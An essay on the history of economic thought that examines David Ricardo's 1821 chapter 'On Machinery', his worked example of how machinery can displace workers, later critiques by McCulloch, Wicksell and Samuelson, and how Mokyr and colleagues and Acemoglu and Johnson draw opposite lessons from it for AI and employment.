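# Ricardo's "On Machinery" in histories of economists' worry about machines and jobs

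## What Ricardo argued about machines and workers

David Ricardo (1772–1823) was the leading economist of his day. In 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery", he gave up his earlier opinion that machines benefit every class and wrote that they can put workers out of work and lower their standard of living. Surveys of automation still return to the chapter because such a prominent economist changed his mind in print, and because people who fear machines and people who don't can both cite the change. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth 2015) quotes the chapter in its history of these fears, and Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) discuss it alongside the collapse of hand weavers' wages.

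### The view he gave up

Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* first appeared in 1817, and "On Machinery" is chapter 31 of the third edition. The chapter opens with the opinion he was abandoning, that a labour-saving machine was a general good apart from the trouble of moving capital and workers from one trade to another. He had reasoned that the first user of the machine would make large profits until competition brought the price of the product down to its cost. Landlords and capitalists would then gain as consumers, since the same money income would buy more. Workers would gain in the same way as long as their money wages held up, and Ricardo had expected them to, because the employer would still have as much capital as before and would still want to use it.

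In Ricardo's example, new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital used to pay them would still exist, and its owners would use it to make something else. Quoting Adam Smith, he argued that they would find buyers because a person's desire for food is limited, while the desire for other goods seems not to be.

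Ricardo was not quite right when he added that he was not aware of having published anything on machinery that he needed to retract. Amendola and Gaffard (2009), in *Revisiting the ‘machinery effect’*, quote an 1815 essay in which he treated it as beyond question that improved machinery tends to raise real wages, meaning wages measured by what they can buy. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He repeated the point in March 1820 in a letter to John Ramsay McCulloch, a Scottish economist and close ally, who had just written in a review that the first effect of new machinery is to lower wages. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, recounts that McCulloch answered the criticism with an 1821 article denying any lasting loss of employment, and shortly afterwards found that Ricardo now took the opposite view in the third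 edition of the *Principles*. Acemoglu and Johnson connect Ricardo's change of mind with the effect of machines on textile workers.

### The example

Ricardo traced his mistake to the assumption that whenever a society's net income grows, its gross income grows too. In his example, gross produce is the yearly output that covers both wages and profit, and net produce is what remains, as profit and rent, after wages. Owners live on the net produce, but the number of workers they can employ depends on the gross produce, because next year's wages come from it. Ricardo also relied on a distinction between fixed capital, which is held in buildings, tools and machines, and circulating capital, which an employer advances each year as wages, or as the food and goods that wages buy.

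Ricardo then imagined a capitalist who is both a farmer and a maker of necessities, with £20,000 of capital and a profit of 10 per cent. The capitalist has £7,000 in fixed capital and £13,000 in a stock of food and necessities, which he sells to his workers over the year for the £13,000 he pays them in wages. By the year's end they have produced £15,000 worth of new food and necessities. He consumes £2,000 of it as profit, has £13,000 left, and can begin again on the same scale.

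In the second year he sets half the men to build a machine. The third year is the first in which he uses it.

| | Year 1: no machine | Year 2: half the men build the machine | Year 3: machine in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Circulating capital, paid as wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
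| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit, which the owner consumes | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay wages next year | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

Nobody loses work in the second year. The owner still pays £13,000 in wages, and his men still produce £15,000 worth of goods, but half of that value is a machine, which he can't use to pay wages. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 of food and necessities with which to hire workers. The demand for labour falls in the proportion of 13,000 to 5,500, and 58 per cent of the workforce becomes, in Ricardo's word, "redundant".

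The owner has lost nothing. His capital is still £20,000, now divided into £14,500 of fixed capital and £5,500 of circulating capital. With the machine's help, the smaller workforce only has to produce £7,500 a year, which replaces the £5,500 of wages and leaves the same £2,000 profit. Gross produce has halved, but net produce is unchanged. If the machine makes goods cheaper, his £2,000 buys more than it did. Ricardo asked what difference it would make to such an owner whether his gross income was £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000.

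Ricardo thought the effect on workers was the same whatever trade the machine was used in. A clothier who installs a machine no longer needs the cloth he used to exchange for his workers' food. The farmers who grew that food lose their market and move their capital into making cloth for themselves. The country ends up with less food for workers and less demand for their labour.

Ricardo drew four conclusions, which he numbered himself:

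1. Useful machinery always increases the net produce of a country, though after a short interval it does not increase the value of that net produce.
2. Net produce can rise while gross produce falls, and the prospect of a higher net produce is always enough to make owners install the machine.
3. The workers' opinion that machinery is frequently against their interests does not rest "on prejudice and error" and agrees with correct political economy.
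4. If machinery raises net produce so much that gross produce, measured in goods, does not fall, every class gains. Workers gain from cheaper goods, from new savings and from a larger demand for servants.

Ricardo varies the strength of his claim. In one place he says he wishes only to prove that machinery "may" reduce gross produce, but in his second conclusion he writes that it "may, and frequently must" do so. A single invented example can show that this may happen, but Ricardo offered no evidence of how often it does.

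### Horses, servants and soldiers

A further case does not fit the rule that employment follows gross produce. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would give a larger crop even after he allows for interest on their price. He replaces the fifty men with horses. Ricardo observed that net and even gross revenue can then rise while the demand for labour falls, because part of the produce now feeds animals. The fifty men cannot go back to farm work, but they might find work in manufacturing or as servants if the farm's extra income is large enough to employ them as well as the horses. This case seems the more troubling of the two for workers, because they can lose their jobs even when total output rises.

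It also explains why Ricardo cared how the rich spend their money. A landlord who buys furniture employs only the people who made it. If he spends the same sum on food and clothing for servants, the country employs the people who produced those things and the servants too. A war paid for by taxes on income has the same effect, because the demand for soldiers and sailors adds to the ordinary demand for labour. When peace comes, taxpayers go back to buying wine and furniture, and the discharged men compete for work and pull wages down, as had happened in Britain since 1815.

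### What he took back

Near the end of the chapter Ricardo hoped that nobody would conclude from it that machinery should not be encouraged. He had imagined a sudden discovery to make the principle clear. Real discoveries are gradual, and they mostly affect where owners invest new savings and seldom pull capital out of its existing use. As population grows, food becomes more expensive and wages rise, so owners put more of their new capital into machines. "Machinery and labour are in constant competition", he wrote. England therefore had more reason to use machines than America, where food was cheap. He expected the demand for labour to keep growing as capital grew, but more slowly.

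He also expected the damage to be temporary. Cheaper goods let an owner live as well as before on less money and save the difference. These yearly savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the gross revenue the country first lost to the machine. Last, he argued that if a state discourages machines, capital will go abroad. That capital would then employ nobody at home, whereas even capital spent on machines there employs some workers. The country would also trade on bad terms, exchanging goods that took two days' labour for goods that took one.

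Ricardo gave no figures for how soon "soon" would be. The following arithmetic extends his example as an illustration, and is not his or any later economist's. The yearly wage payment has to rise from £5,500 back to £13,000. The illustration assumes that capital still earns 10 per cent and that the owner saves a fixed share of his profit. He might spend all the new capital on wages, or he might divide it between machines and wages in the same proportion as his existing capital, with £5,500 in every £20,000 going to wages.

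| Share of profit saved | Years to recover if all savings go to wages | Years to recover if savings divide as capital now does |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.5 | 18 |
| One fifth | 16 | 43 |
| One tenth | 32 | 86 |

So the recovery comes "soon" only if owners save heavily and spend their savings on hiring. Ricardo himself remarked that a growing share of new capital goes into machines, which suggests that the slower column is more realistic. The table's figures also hold only if no new workers arrive in the meantime. Ricardo was right that the recovery would come, but a weaver who lost his job at forty might well not live to see it.

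### Two readings

Samuel Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, finds opposing messages in the chapter. Ricardo said that technical change harmful to labour was possible, even likely, but then added qualifications that left little need for concern. His readers were divided as a result. McCulloch and Thomas Robert Malthus, Ricardo's friend and regular opponent in economics, thought the chapter supported workers who opposed machines. John Stuart Mill and, in the twentieth century, John Hicks thought it answered those workers' objections.

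The two messages do not strictly contradict each other. Ricardo held both that some workers lose by a machine and that a government would make things worse by resisting it. He left open how large the workers' losses would be and how long they would last, and a reader's guess about that will largely decide which message seems to be the main one. Ishii notes that the American economist Paul Samuelson compared the machinery question to a Rorschach blot.

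### Does the argument hold?

McCulloch protested within weeks. In a letter of 5 June 1821, which Ishii quotes, he complained that nothing could hurt the standing of economics more than to see its most eminent figure defend a set of opinions one day and surrender it the next. He also accused Ricardo of joining Malthus, who believed that an economy could produce more goods than it had buyers for. Ricardo replied that his case was the reverse, since in his example output falls and demand falls with it. McCulloch apologised for that charge and turned to a stronger argument, that employers install machines to make goods more cheaply, and gross produce cannot shrink without prices rising. In his own *Principles* he argued that, by Ricardo's logic, a manufacturer with £10,000 of capital and £1,000 of profit could replace all his workers and be content to make one-eleventh of his former cloth. McCulloch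 objected that nobody would invest a fortune in an engine, and risk a change in fashions, merely to earn what he was earning already.

Nassau Senior reported in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that Britain had consumed less than 100,000 pounds of cotton wool a year before the spinning jenny and now consumed 190 million. Home consumption of cotton cloth had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28. These figures count against the word "frequently", but they do not refute Ricardo's example. They describe one trade over decades in which capital was growing, while his claim was about the whole country's output in the years just after a machine arrives.

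The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell raised a deeper objection at the start of the twentieth century. He thought Ricardo's analysis was incomplete. Workers who lose their jobs compete for others, he argued, and wages fall. The lower wage makes the old labour-intensive methods profitable again, so employers who still use them hire the workers. Wicksell imagined ten estates with a hundred labourers each, a wage of 500 shillings, and a product of 100,000 shillings per estate. One owner adopts a new method and dismisses fifty men. His product drops to 77,500 shillings, but his profit rises from 50,000 to 52,500. When the wage then falls to 450 shillings, the nine old estates hire five men each and the estate using the new method takes back five. Everyone is employed again, and total product has risen slightly, from 1,000,000 shillings to 1,001,500.

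Ricardo described this mechanism in a letter to McCulloch in March 1820, arguing that if one steam engine lowered the price of labour, no other employer would have a reason to prefer an engine. He left the argument out of his chapter a year later.

In Wicksell's result, the labourers' total wages fall by 50,000 shillings, a tenth, and the owners gain 51,500. He agreed with Ricardo that a machine can hurt workers and disputed only the claim that it can reduce total output. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, therefore gives Wicksell's conclusion as being that innovation benefits everyone if some scheme shares the profits.

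Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, defended even Ricardo's claim that machinery can reduce total output. Wicksell had believed that output could not fall after a worthwhile invention in an efficient economy, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Samuelson used an example with robots to show that it could. He also restored Ricardo's assumption, which Wicksell did not share, that population adjusts until wages settle in the long run at subsistence, the level that just maintains the working population. If wages cannot stay below that level, displaced workers cannot regain work by accepting lower pay. Population shrinks, total wages fall by more than profit and rent rise, and gross produce falls.

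Wicksell's example of the estates gives a different result if the wage is fixed. At 500 shillings, only ten of the fifty dismissed men can produce enough to be worth hiring. Total product falls to 982,500 shillings, while the owners' profit still rises by 2,500. (This variation is again an illustration and not Samuelson's.) Wicksell is right about output if the number of workers is fixed and the wage can change, while Ricardo is right if the wage is fixed and the number of workers can change. Ricardo's assumption looks harsh today, and it did not fully describe England in 1821 either, where poor relief could top up wages that had fallen too low to live on.

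In *The Classical Classical Fallacy* (1994), Samuelson put Ricardo on a list of economists, from James Steuart to Karl Marx, who he said had persisted in a flagrant error. They thought that the demand for labour comes from circulating capital alone, so that turning some of it into fixed capital must reduce employment or wages. Amendola and Gaffard reply that Samuelson misread what the classical economists meant by a wage fund, the limited stock of capital that employers set aside in advance to pay wages. On their account, the fund was capital not yet committed to any form, and Ricardo was describing the period in which an economy ties that capital up in machines that do not yet produce anything. Hicks built a formal model of this transition, in which output falls for a while and employment falls with it. His result supports Ricardo's example as an account of the move from one technique to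 another, but gives less support to using it as an argument that machines cause permanent unemployment.

Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, instead looked for unstated assumptions that would produce Ricardo's exact numbers, and they found a set that does. In it, farmers cultivate land of several qualities, the worst land in use sets the rate of profit for everyone, and the new machine is useful only on some better land. The first farmer to install it makes an extra profit, which gives him the motive that McCulloch could not find. Competition for the better land then raises its rent, and the gain passes to the landlord. Profit returns to 10 per cent, and employment drops from 13,000 to 5,500, as Ricardo said.

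Ricardo's example of the clothier is weaker. If workers wear the cloth, a better way of making it raises the rate of profit throughout the economy, and the economy starts to grow. Ricardo's figures then hold only if the new method is no better than the old one, which Freni and Salvadori call too strong an assumption. They still think employment could fall in less extreme cases, because growth might be too small to make up for the lost jobs.

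The effect on employment also depends on how landlords spend their new rent. If they buy luxuries produced by labour alone, total employment recovers provided the machine yields a surplus of at least 8,250 units of corn, in an economy that previously produced 15,000 net of rent. If making the luxuries also takes fixed capital, recovery is certain only above 165,000 units. Adopting the machine gradually reduces the harm, though Freni and Salvadori still expect employment to end up below its old level. These results assume that the economy was not growing when the machine was introduced. In a growing economy, they conclude, growth absorbs the displaced workers, and the harm is a temporary slowdown with some unemployment between jobs.

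## Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's use of Ricardo as a fear that history refuted

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, treat Ricardo's chapter as a forecast that failed. They ask whether today's fears about technology differ from earlier ones, and try to answer by examining how well past economists judged the machines of their own time. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, later won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. EconPapers listed 259 citations of the paper in December 2025, so many readers have probably encountered its verdict on Ricardo without reading his chapter.

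### Three old anxieties

Mokyr and colleagues discuss three fears about technology. The one relevant to Ricardo is that machines will take people's jobs and widen inequality. The second is that technology degrades work or, in recent versions, that it will abolish work and leave people without a purpose. The third is that invention is declining, which seems inconsistent with a fear that machines are about to do everything.

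Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth argue that all three worries are old. Adam Smith worried in 1776 that a life spent on a few simple operations makes a person stupid, and Karl Marx wrote about the alienation of factory workers in 1844. John Stuart Mill thought in 1848 that the most advanced countries needed better distribution more than they needed more output. The physicist Albert Michelson declared in 1903 that scientists had already found the important laws of nature. Such worries are often voiced when growth is weak, as in the 1930s and the late 1970s.

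Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth mention Ricardo twice. The first mention is in a paragraph on the divided opinions of early economists, straight after Thomas Mortimer, who wrote in 1772 that he hoped never to see machines such as saw mills because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". The pairing is a little odd in a paragraph about divided opinion, since both men are cited for their worries. Twelve pages later, Mokyr and colleagues conclude that if someone as brilliant as Ricardo could be "so terribly wrong" about how machines would affect the total demand for labour, modern economists should be careful about announcing the end of work.

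### The case that the fear failed

Mokyr and colleagues hold that machines did not cost jobs on a large scale in the Industrial Revolution, even though an economist can show in theory that a machine might. They think historians have exaggerated the part that machines played in the riots of the period. The Luddites of Nottingham cared more about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire machines were a convenient target in quarrels with employers, and the Captain Swing rioters of 1830–32 resented cheap Irish labour as much as threshing machines. Only the wool croppers of Yorkshire clearly set out to stop mechanisation. Workers' leaders also complained about long hours in the mills, which suggests that work was not running out.

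The argument from long hours is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only people who had jobs in mills. Hand workers could be short of work in the same town where mill workers were overworked. Britain also did not count its unemployed in those years, which partly explains the lack of evidence for mass unemployment.

Their explanation of why work survived is more convincing. The early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created a need for mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the factories and accountants to manage the firms. Inventors also created new products, which brought new trades, so a displaced weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator. Mokyr and colleagues say that economists of the time essentially missed this. Ricardo did not foresee trades such as telegraphy either, but he still agreed with Smith that people's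 desire for goods other than food has no clear limit. He doubted that an owner who had put his wage money into a machine would have enough left to hire people to make those goods.

Mokyr and colleagues also note that most economists outside the Marxist tradition had lost interest in the machinery question by the late nineteenth century. Mill had conceded that improvements might hurt workers for a time, but doubted that they often hurt the working classes as a whole. Marx thought technological unemployment was a serious problem under capitalism, though he too expected machines to bring prosperity eventually, after a revolution. In 1889 David Wells found little evidence that machinery had hurt labour, and in 1896 Arthur Hadley observed that employment had grown noticeably in the trades where machinery had improved most.

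Knut Wicksell returned to the question in 1901, calling the inventor "not infrequently" an enemy of labour but expecting wages to recover as capital accumulated. The American economist J. B. Clark wrote in 1907 that workers need progress, which cannot happen without temporarily displacing some of them. Mokyr and colleagues treat these two views as roughly the consensus of the profession. The Depression unsettled that consensus. Ewan Clague, a labour economist, predicted in 1935 that machines would displace workers faster than employers could reabsorb them, and that the surplus of older workers would disappear through "age and death". Edna Lonigan of the US Department of Labor replied in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines, and blamed a price system that was failing to create new jobs.

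Most of these writers expected machines to hurt some workers for a while and help workers later. Ricardo's chapter fits that view quite well, and Wicksell's remark about accumulation is close to something Ricardo wrote eighty years earlier. Ricardo is therefore an odd choice as the economist whose fear proved wrong.

The evidence on wages makes the choice odder. Mokyr and colleagues report Charles Feinstein's estimate that British wages hardly rose before 1815 and by the mid-1850s were less than 30 per cent above their 1780s level, a rise of under 0.4 per cent a year. An earlier study by Mokyr found that consumption grew by well under half a per cent a year between the late 1810s and the late 1840s. Mokyr and colleagues concede that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity, and that factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving.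 They still maintain that the Luddites' fear of impoverishment did not come true, a claim that fits the Luddites' grandchildren much better than the Luddites themselves.

Others can easily leave out this concession when they retell the argument. City AM's *Ignore the doom-merchants*, a newspaper column about the article, repeats the points about riots, long hours and new jobs but omits the decades of slow wage growth. It also connects Ricardo with the fear that ideas are running out, which Mokyr and colleagues illustrate with Mill instead.

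### The chapter behind the quotation

Mokyr and colleagues join two sentences from different paragraphs of Ricardo into one quotation. Ricardo writes in the first that replacing human labour with machinery is often very injurious to labourers, and in the second that "[It]" may make the population redundant and worsen the labourer's condition. Their "[It]" replaces Ricardo's phrase "the same cause which may increase the net revenue of the country".

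The shortened version keeps Ricardo's conclusion but omits his reason for it. He argued that the same machine can raise the income owners live on (net produce) while shrinking the total output that supports workers (gross produce). Without this contrast, he seems to say only that machines replace people.

Mokyr and colleagues supply a different reason, in a passage that draws on the historian Maxine Berg's 1980 book about the machinery question. They say that Ricardo held a wage-fund theory, in which money spent on machinery comes out of the money available to pay workers. In its strict form, the theory says that employers begin the year with a fixed stock of capital for wages, so the average wage equals that stock divided by the number of workers. Suppose the fund is £13,000 and there are 1,300 workers, who then earn £10 each. If employers put £7,500 into a machine, £5,500 remains. Either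 all 1,300 workers stay on at about £4 4s. 7d., or 550 of them keep their £10 and the other 750 have no work. (The number of workers is invented, while the sums are Ricardo's.)

Part of the chapter fits this description. Ricardo's owner pays each year's wages from a stock of food and necessities that he holds at the start, and the machine reduces that stock. The farmer who buys horses likewise feeds them with what used to feed his men. But a wage fund explains why the wage money falls, not why the owner is content to leave it at the lower level. To explain that, Ricardo needed the point about net produce, which is that the owner's own income is as large as before.

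"Wage fund" is a usable label for the first step of Ricardo's example, but it describes his argument poorly. Elsewhere in the chapter, wages come from income rather than from a fund of capital. Landlords hire servants out of their yearly income, and the state pays soldiers out of taxes on income. Ricardo also thought it mattered to workers how the rich spent their money, which would make little sense if a fixed stock of capital settled the demand for labour in advance. Freni and Salvadori derived his employment figures another way, from competition for land and a common rate of profit.

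Mokyr and colleagues then add that Ricardo thought his case was rather restrictive and expected higher productivity to bring more saving and eventually more demand for labour. This is a fair summary. In a post about the article for LSE Business Review, they even group him with Mill as an optimist who conceded that machines might cause unemployment in the short term. It is hard to see how someone with these views could be "so terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labour.

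Ricardo expected the demand for labour to keep growing, though more slowly than capital, so that capital per worker would rise. In the long run it did. His remark that machines "frequently must" reduce gross produce fits the record less well, since British output grew throughout the period. He may also have been too hopeful in expecting savings to make up the loss "soon". Slow wage growth is evidence against that word at most, and war and a growing population also held wages down.

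### From one failed forecast to the end of work

Even if Ricardo had been completely wrong, that would show only that clever economists can misjudge machines, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction. Mokyr and colleagues make a fairly confident forecast themselves when they call lasting technological unemployment "highly unlikely". That forecast needs support other than Ricardo's mistake, and they offer two main reasons: the new work that has always appeared so far and the principle of comparative advantage.

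The new work of the nineteenth century depended on what machines could not do. Mokyr and colleagues write that the machines of the time replaced strength and dexterity but "could not reason, compare, compute, read, smell, sense, hear" or make quick decisions. Ricardo assumed the same limit when he wrote that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a September 2015 reply to Mokyr and colleagues, explains that this limit mattered because every machine from the potter's wheel to the assembly line needed a human brain to keep it on course. A machine that made muscles or fingers less valuable therefore created a use for brains, and the gain more than made up for the loss.

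In 2015 Mokyr and colleagues already saw this limit weakening, and they called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. By late 2026 the limit no longer applies to a large part of mental work. AI systems read, compute, compare and reason, and they carry out long tasks with little help. People keep an advantage in much physical work and in jobs where the customer wants a human being, but that leaves them less work to move into than Victorian workers had.

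Mass unemployment does not follow automatically. Jed Kolko, a former US under secretary for economic affairs, discussed with EconoFact why AI was visible in share prices, investment and electricity demand but hardly at all in labour markets, "at least not yet". Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. Both may be right, but the nineteenth century has become a poorer guide because what protected workers then is weaker now.

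Ricardo himself developed the principle of comparative advantage to explain trade between countries. It holds that two parties gain when each specialises in the work where its lead is greatest or its lag is smallest, even if one of them is better at everything. Mokyr and colleagues infer that most workers will still have useful tasks however capable robots become. The invented figures below show how this works.

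| | Reports written in an hour | Meals cooked in an hour | Reports given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up two reports to make a meal, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to keep the machine on reports and let the person cook. Mokyr and colleagues call it nonsensical to imagine that computers could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity. They are right that nobody can have a comparative advantage in everything, but it is possible to have an absolute advantage in everything, as the machine in the table does.

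Comparative advantage does not guarantee a good wage. Suppose machine time costs $20 an hour and the machine cooks a meal for 40 cents. A person who cooks five meals an hour can then earn at most $2 an hour. If machine time falls to $1 an hour, that limit falls to 10 cents, though the person's comparative advantage is unchanged. Ten cents still buys the cooking of five meals, since cooking has become cheaper too, but the person also needs ingredients and somewhere to live. Those depend on land, which need not become cheaper and which the owners of machines may want for other purposes. Ricardo's horses competed with his labourers for food in much the same way. The wage holds up better if machine time stays scarce and expensive, but we can't tell from the principle of comparative advantage whether it will.

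Equitable Growth makes this objection with what it calls "peak horse". A century ago, somebody could have used the article's reasoning to argue that most horses would always have useful tasks. Yet the number of horses in the United States fell sharply after the 1910s, because an additional horse was no longer worth the cost of its feed and care. The comparison is limited, since a horse cannot learn a new trade, own a share in a tractor factory or vote. The reply is itself mainly concerned with people who own no property. The comparison still shows that having useful work to do doesn't guarantee earning enough to live on.

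Mokyr and colleagues seem to partly accept this. They think governments may have to top up some workers' wages through redistribution and provide food, housing, education and health care. The economist Tyler Cowen relies on comparative advantage too. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, he considers mass unemployment unlikely and expects people to have more leisure instead. How much they welcome it will depend on what they earn in the hours they still work.

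### What Mokyr has said since

Mokyr has kept to the article's answer. In a 2025 interview with Aventine, *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, he cited the article when asked whether AI might destroy jobs without creating new ones, and summed up its answer to "is this time different?" as "basically: No". He said that his grandmother in 1910 could not have imagined a video game designer, and that the real problem is a shortage of workers, because populations are ageing and people work fewer hours over a lifetime. But he also said it would be "rash and irresponsible" of him to predict how AI will change things, and it is not obvious why jobs should be an exception.

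A shortage of workers makes it easier for displaced people to find new jobs, but it also gives employers a reason to replace them with machines. Ricardo observed that owners often cannot use a machine until wages rise. Smith (2026), in *Labor shortages and industrial advancement*, reports that wartime labour shortages pushed English farmers to adopt labour-saving machines during the Industrial Revolution.

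Mokyr worries more about institutions than about AI. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025), he said he did not expect any of the pessimistic predictions about AI to come true. He said some people always lose from progress and recommended more flexible training for them. He also said that earlier technologies had arrived slowly enough for labour relations and the organisation of work to adjust, but that institutions could fail to keep up with very quick change, which would cause trouble for societies. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, his Nobel lecture, calls AI a "fabulous" research assistant and argues mainly against the fear that progress is ending, but he repeats the worry about speed. By November 2026, in Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, he thought that investment in AI looked like a bubble, but he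 still wanted faster progress because climate change and ageing populations are urgent problems.

Others are more worried about jobs. Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 prize, said that governments should regulate AI because it could destroy jobs, according to Khaleej Times' *Job-destroying potential* (2025). The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 200 experts, including Nobel laureates, warned of job losses and of a transformation faster than the Industrial Revolution.

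Ricardo also considered speed when he softened his chapter, since he expected real machines to arrive more gradually than the one in his example. If AI spreads as fast as Mokyr fears it might, it will resemble the machine in that example more closely than the cotton machinery of 1821 did.

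## Acemoglu and Johnson's use of Ricardo as a warning that came true

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, draw the opposite lesson from the same chapter. In their view, Ricardo's mistake was the optimism he held until about 1820. They believe he then saw what was happening to the hand weavers of Lancashire and was honest enough to change his mind in print.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson teach at MIT and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. The optimism they have in mind is the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the belief that whatever raises an economy's total productivity will eventually raise wages too. They think it is still the conventional view and that people now apply it to AI. The Thompson of their title is the historian E. P. Thompson, who described in *The Making of the English Working Class* how factories took away workers' independence.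 Ricardo had little to say about who holds power in a workplace, so they draw on Thompson for that.

### How wages can fall while output rises

An employer deciding whether to hire another worker cares about how much that worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. This often moves with average output per worker, and in the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for an economy's output, the two are exactly proportional. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation can make them diverge. When a machine takes over a task, the remaining workers produce more per head, but another worker may add less than before because the machine already does the work that person would have done.

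Suppose every worker earns what the last one hired adds to output. The wage then equals output per worker multiplied by the share of output that goes to wages. Automation tends to raise output per worker and lower the share that goes to wages, so the wage can rise or fall, as these invented figures show.

| | Output per worker | Share going to wages | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £100 | 60% | £60 |
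| Automation with a modest gain in output | £130 | 40% | £52 |
| Automation with a large gain in output | £160 | 40% | £64 |

Even the large gain helps workers much less than owners. Output per worker rises by £60 and the wage by £4.

Spinning was a case where the gain was large enough. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. With Samuel Crompton's mule of 1780 it took 2,000, and by about 1795 only 300. Hand spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked at home on handlooms, and many spinners took up weaving. In the good years between 1780 and 1800, weavers reportedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. When the power loom arrived, spinning was already mechanised, so weavers had no similar neighbouring trade to move into.

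New kinds of work can also restore the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think this began in Britain with the railways in the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Factory owners had an understanding not to hire people who had quit another local mill.

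Ricardo reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his chapter, a machine hurts workers because its owner has put into it the capital that used to pay their wages, and total output falls. He defended this in a letter to McCulloch of 18 June 1821 (*The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*). In his example, a clothier makes 10,000 yards of cloth worth £2 a yard and pays 9,000 of them in wages, which leaves him 1,000 yards, worth £2,000. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500. The price falls to £1 10s. a yard, and his profit rises to £2,250. The higher profit gives the owner the motive that McCulloch had said was missing, and cloth becomes cheaper even though 70 per cent less of it is made.

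In Ricardo's example, the country ends up with less cloth. But Britain's cotton industry grew, with raw cotton imports rising from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. If the power loom changed Ricardo's mind, he chose a strange example to explain why.

Ricardo's example of a farmer who replaces men with horses is closer to Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, since in that example output can rise while the demand for labour falls. They also quote an even closer remark from his letter of 30 June 1821, that if machinery could do all the work people do now, "there would be no demand for labor". But Ricardo wrote the letter six weeks after the new edition went on sale, so the remark is evidence of where his argument led him but not of what started it.

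### What changed his mind

Acemoglu and Johnson think it likely that events around 1819 influenced Ricardo's change of mind, though they concede that nobody has found the moment when it happened. He entered Parliament that year and joined its Select Committee on the Poor Laws, which dealt with relief for the poor. In his first speech, in March, he named inadequate wages as one of two great evils in need of a remedy. Weavers' complaints had been growing louder since the previous year. In August soldiers broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who were calling for parliamentary reform, an attack soon known as the Peterloo Massacre.

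But these events all came before Ricardo's best-known statement of his old view. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, dates his remark that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour to 16 December 1819, four months after Peterloo. The House was discussing the mill owner Robert Owen's plan to relieve distress by settling the poor in villages where they would farm with spades. Ricardo knew that people were short of work, and said in the same speech that the country needed a demand for labour. But he blamed the distress on too little capital for a growing population, and on corn laws that drove capital abroad by making food expensive. Three months later he repeated the remark about machinery to McCulloch.

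The main rival explanation for Ricardo's change of mind is the influence of John Barton, whose 1817 pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes argued that money spent on machinery employs fewer people than money spent on wages. Acemoglu and Johnson set this explanation aside because Ricardo had already considered and rejected Barton's argument while drafting his first edition. They infer that something else changed his mind later.

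The letter they rely on, dated 20 May 1817, is less of a rejection than that. Ricardo called it "undoubtedly true" that capital put into machinery and buildings gives "less permanent employment to labour" and reduces the demand for men. But he disputed that this made the country poorer. In his example, workers employed for £1,000 produce £1,100 worth of goods but consume £1,000 of it, while a steam engine bought for the same sum yields £100 with nobody to feed. The net gain is £100 either way. He added that the example was unreal, because no machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labour of man", and somebody has to regulate the engine, fetch its coal and repair it. He also referred Barton to pages of his "late publication", so the first edition was already out.

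In 1817 Ricardo already distinguished between gross and net produce, the distinction on which his later chapter depends. But he was looking at net produce and thought it was enough to answer the question. To reach his 1821 view, he had to notice that workers depend on gross produce.

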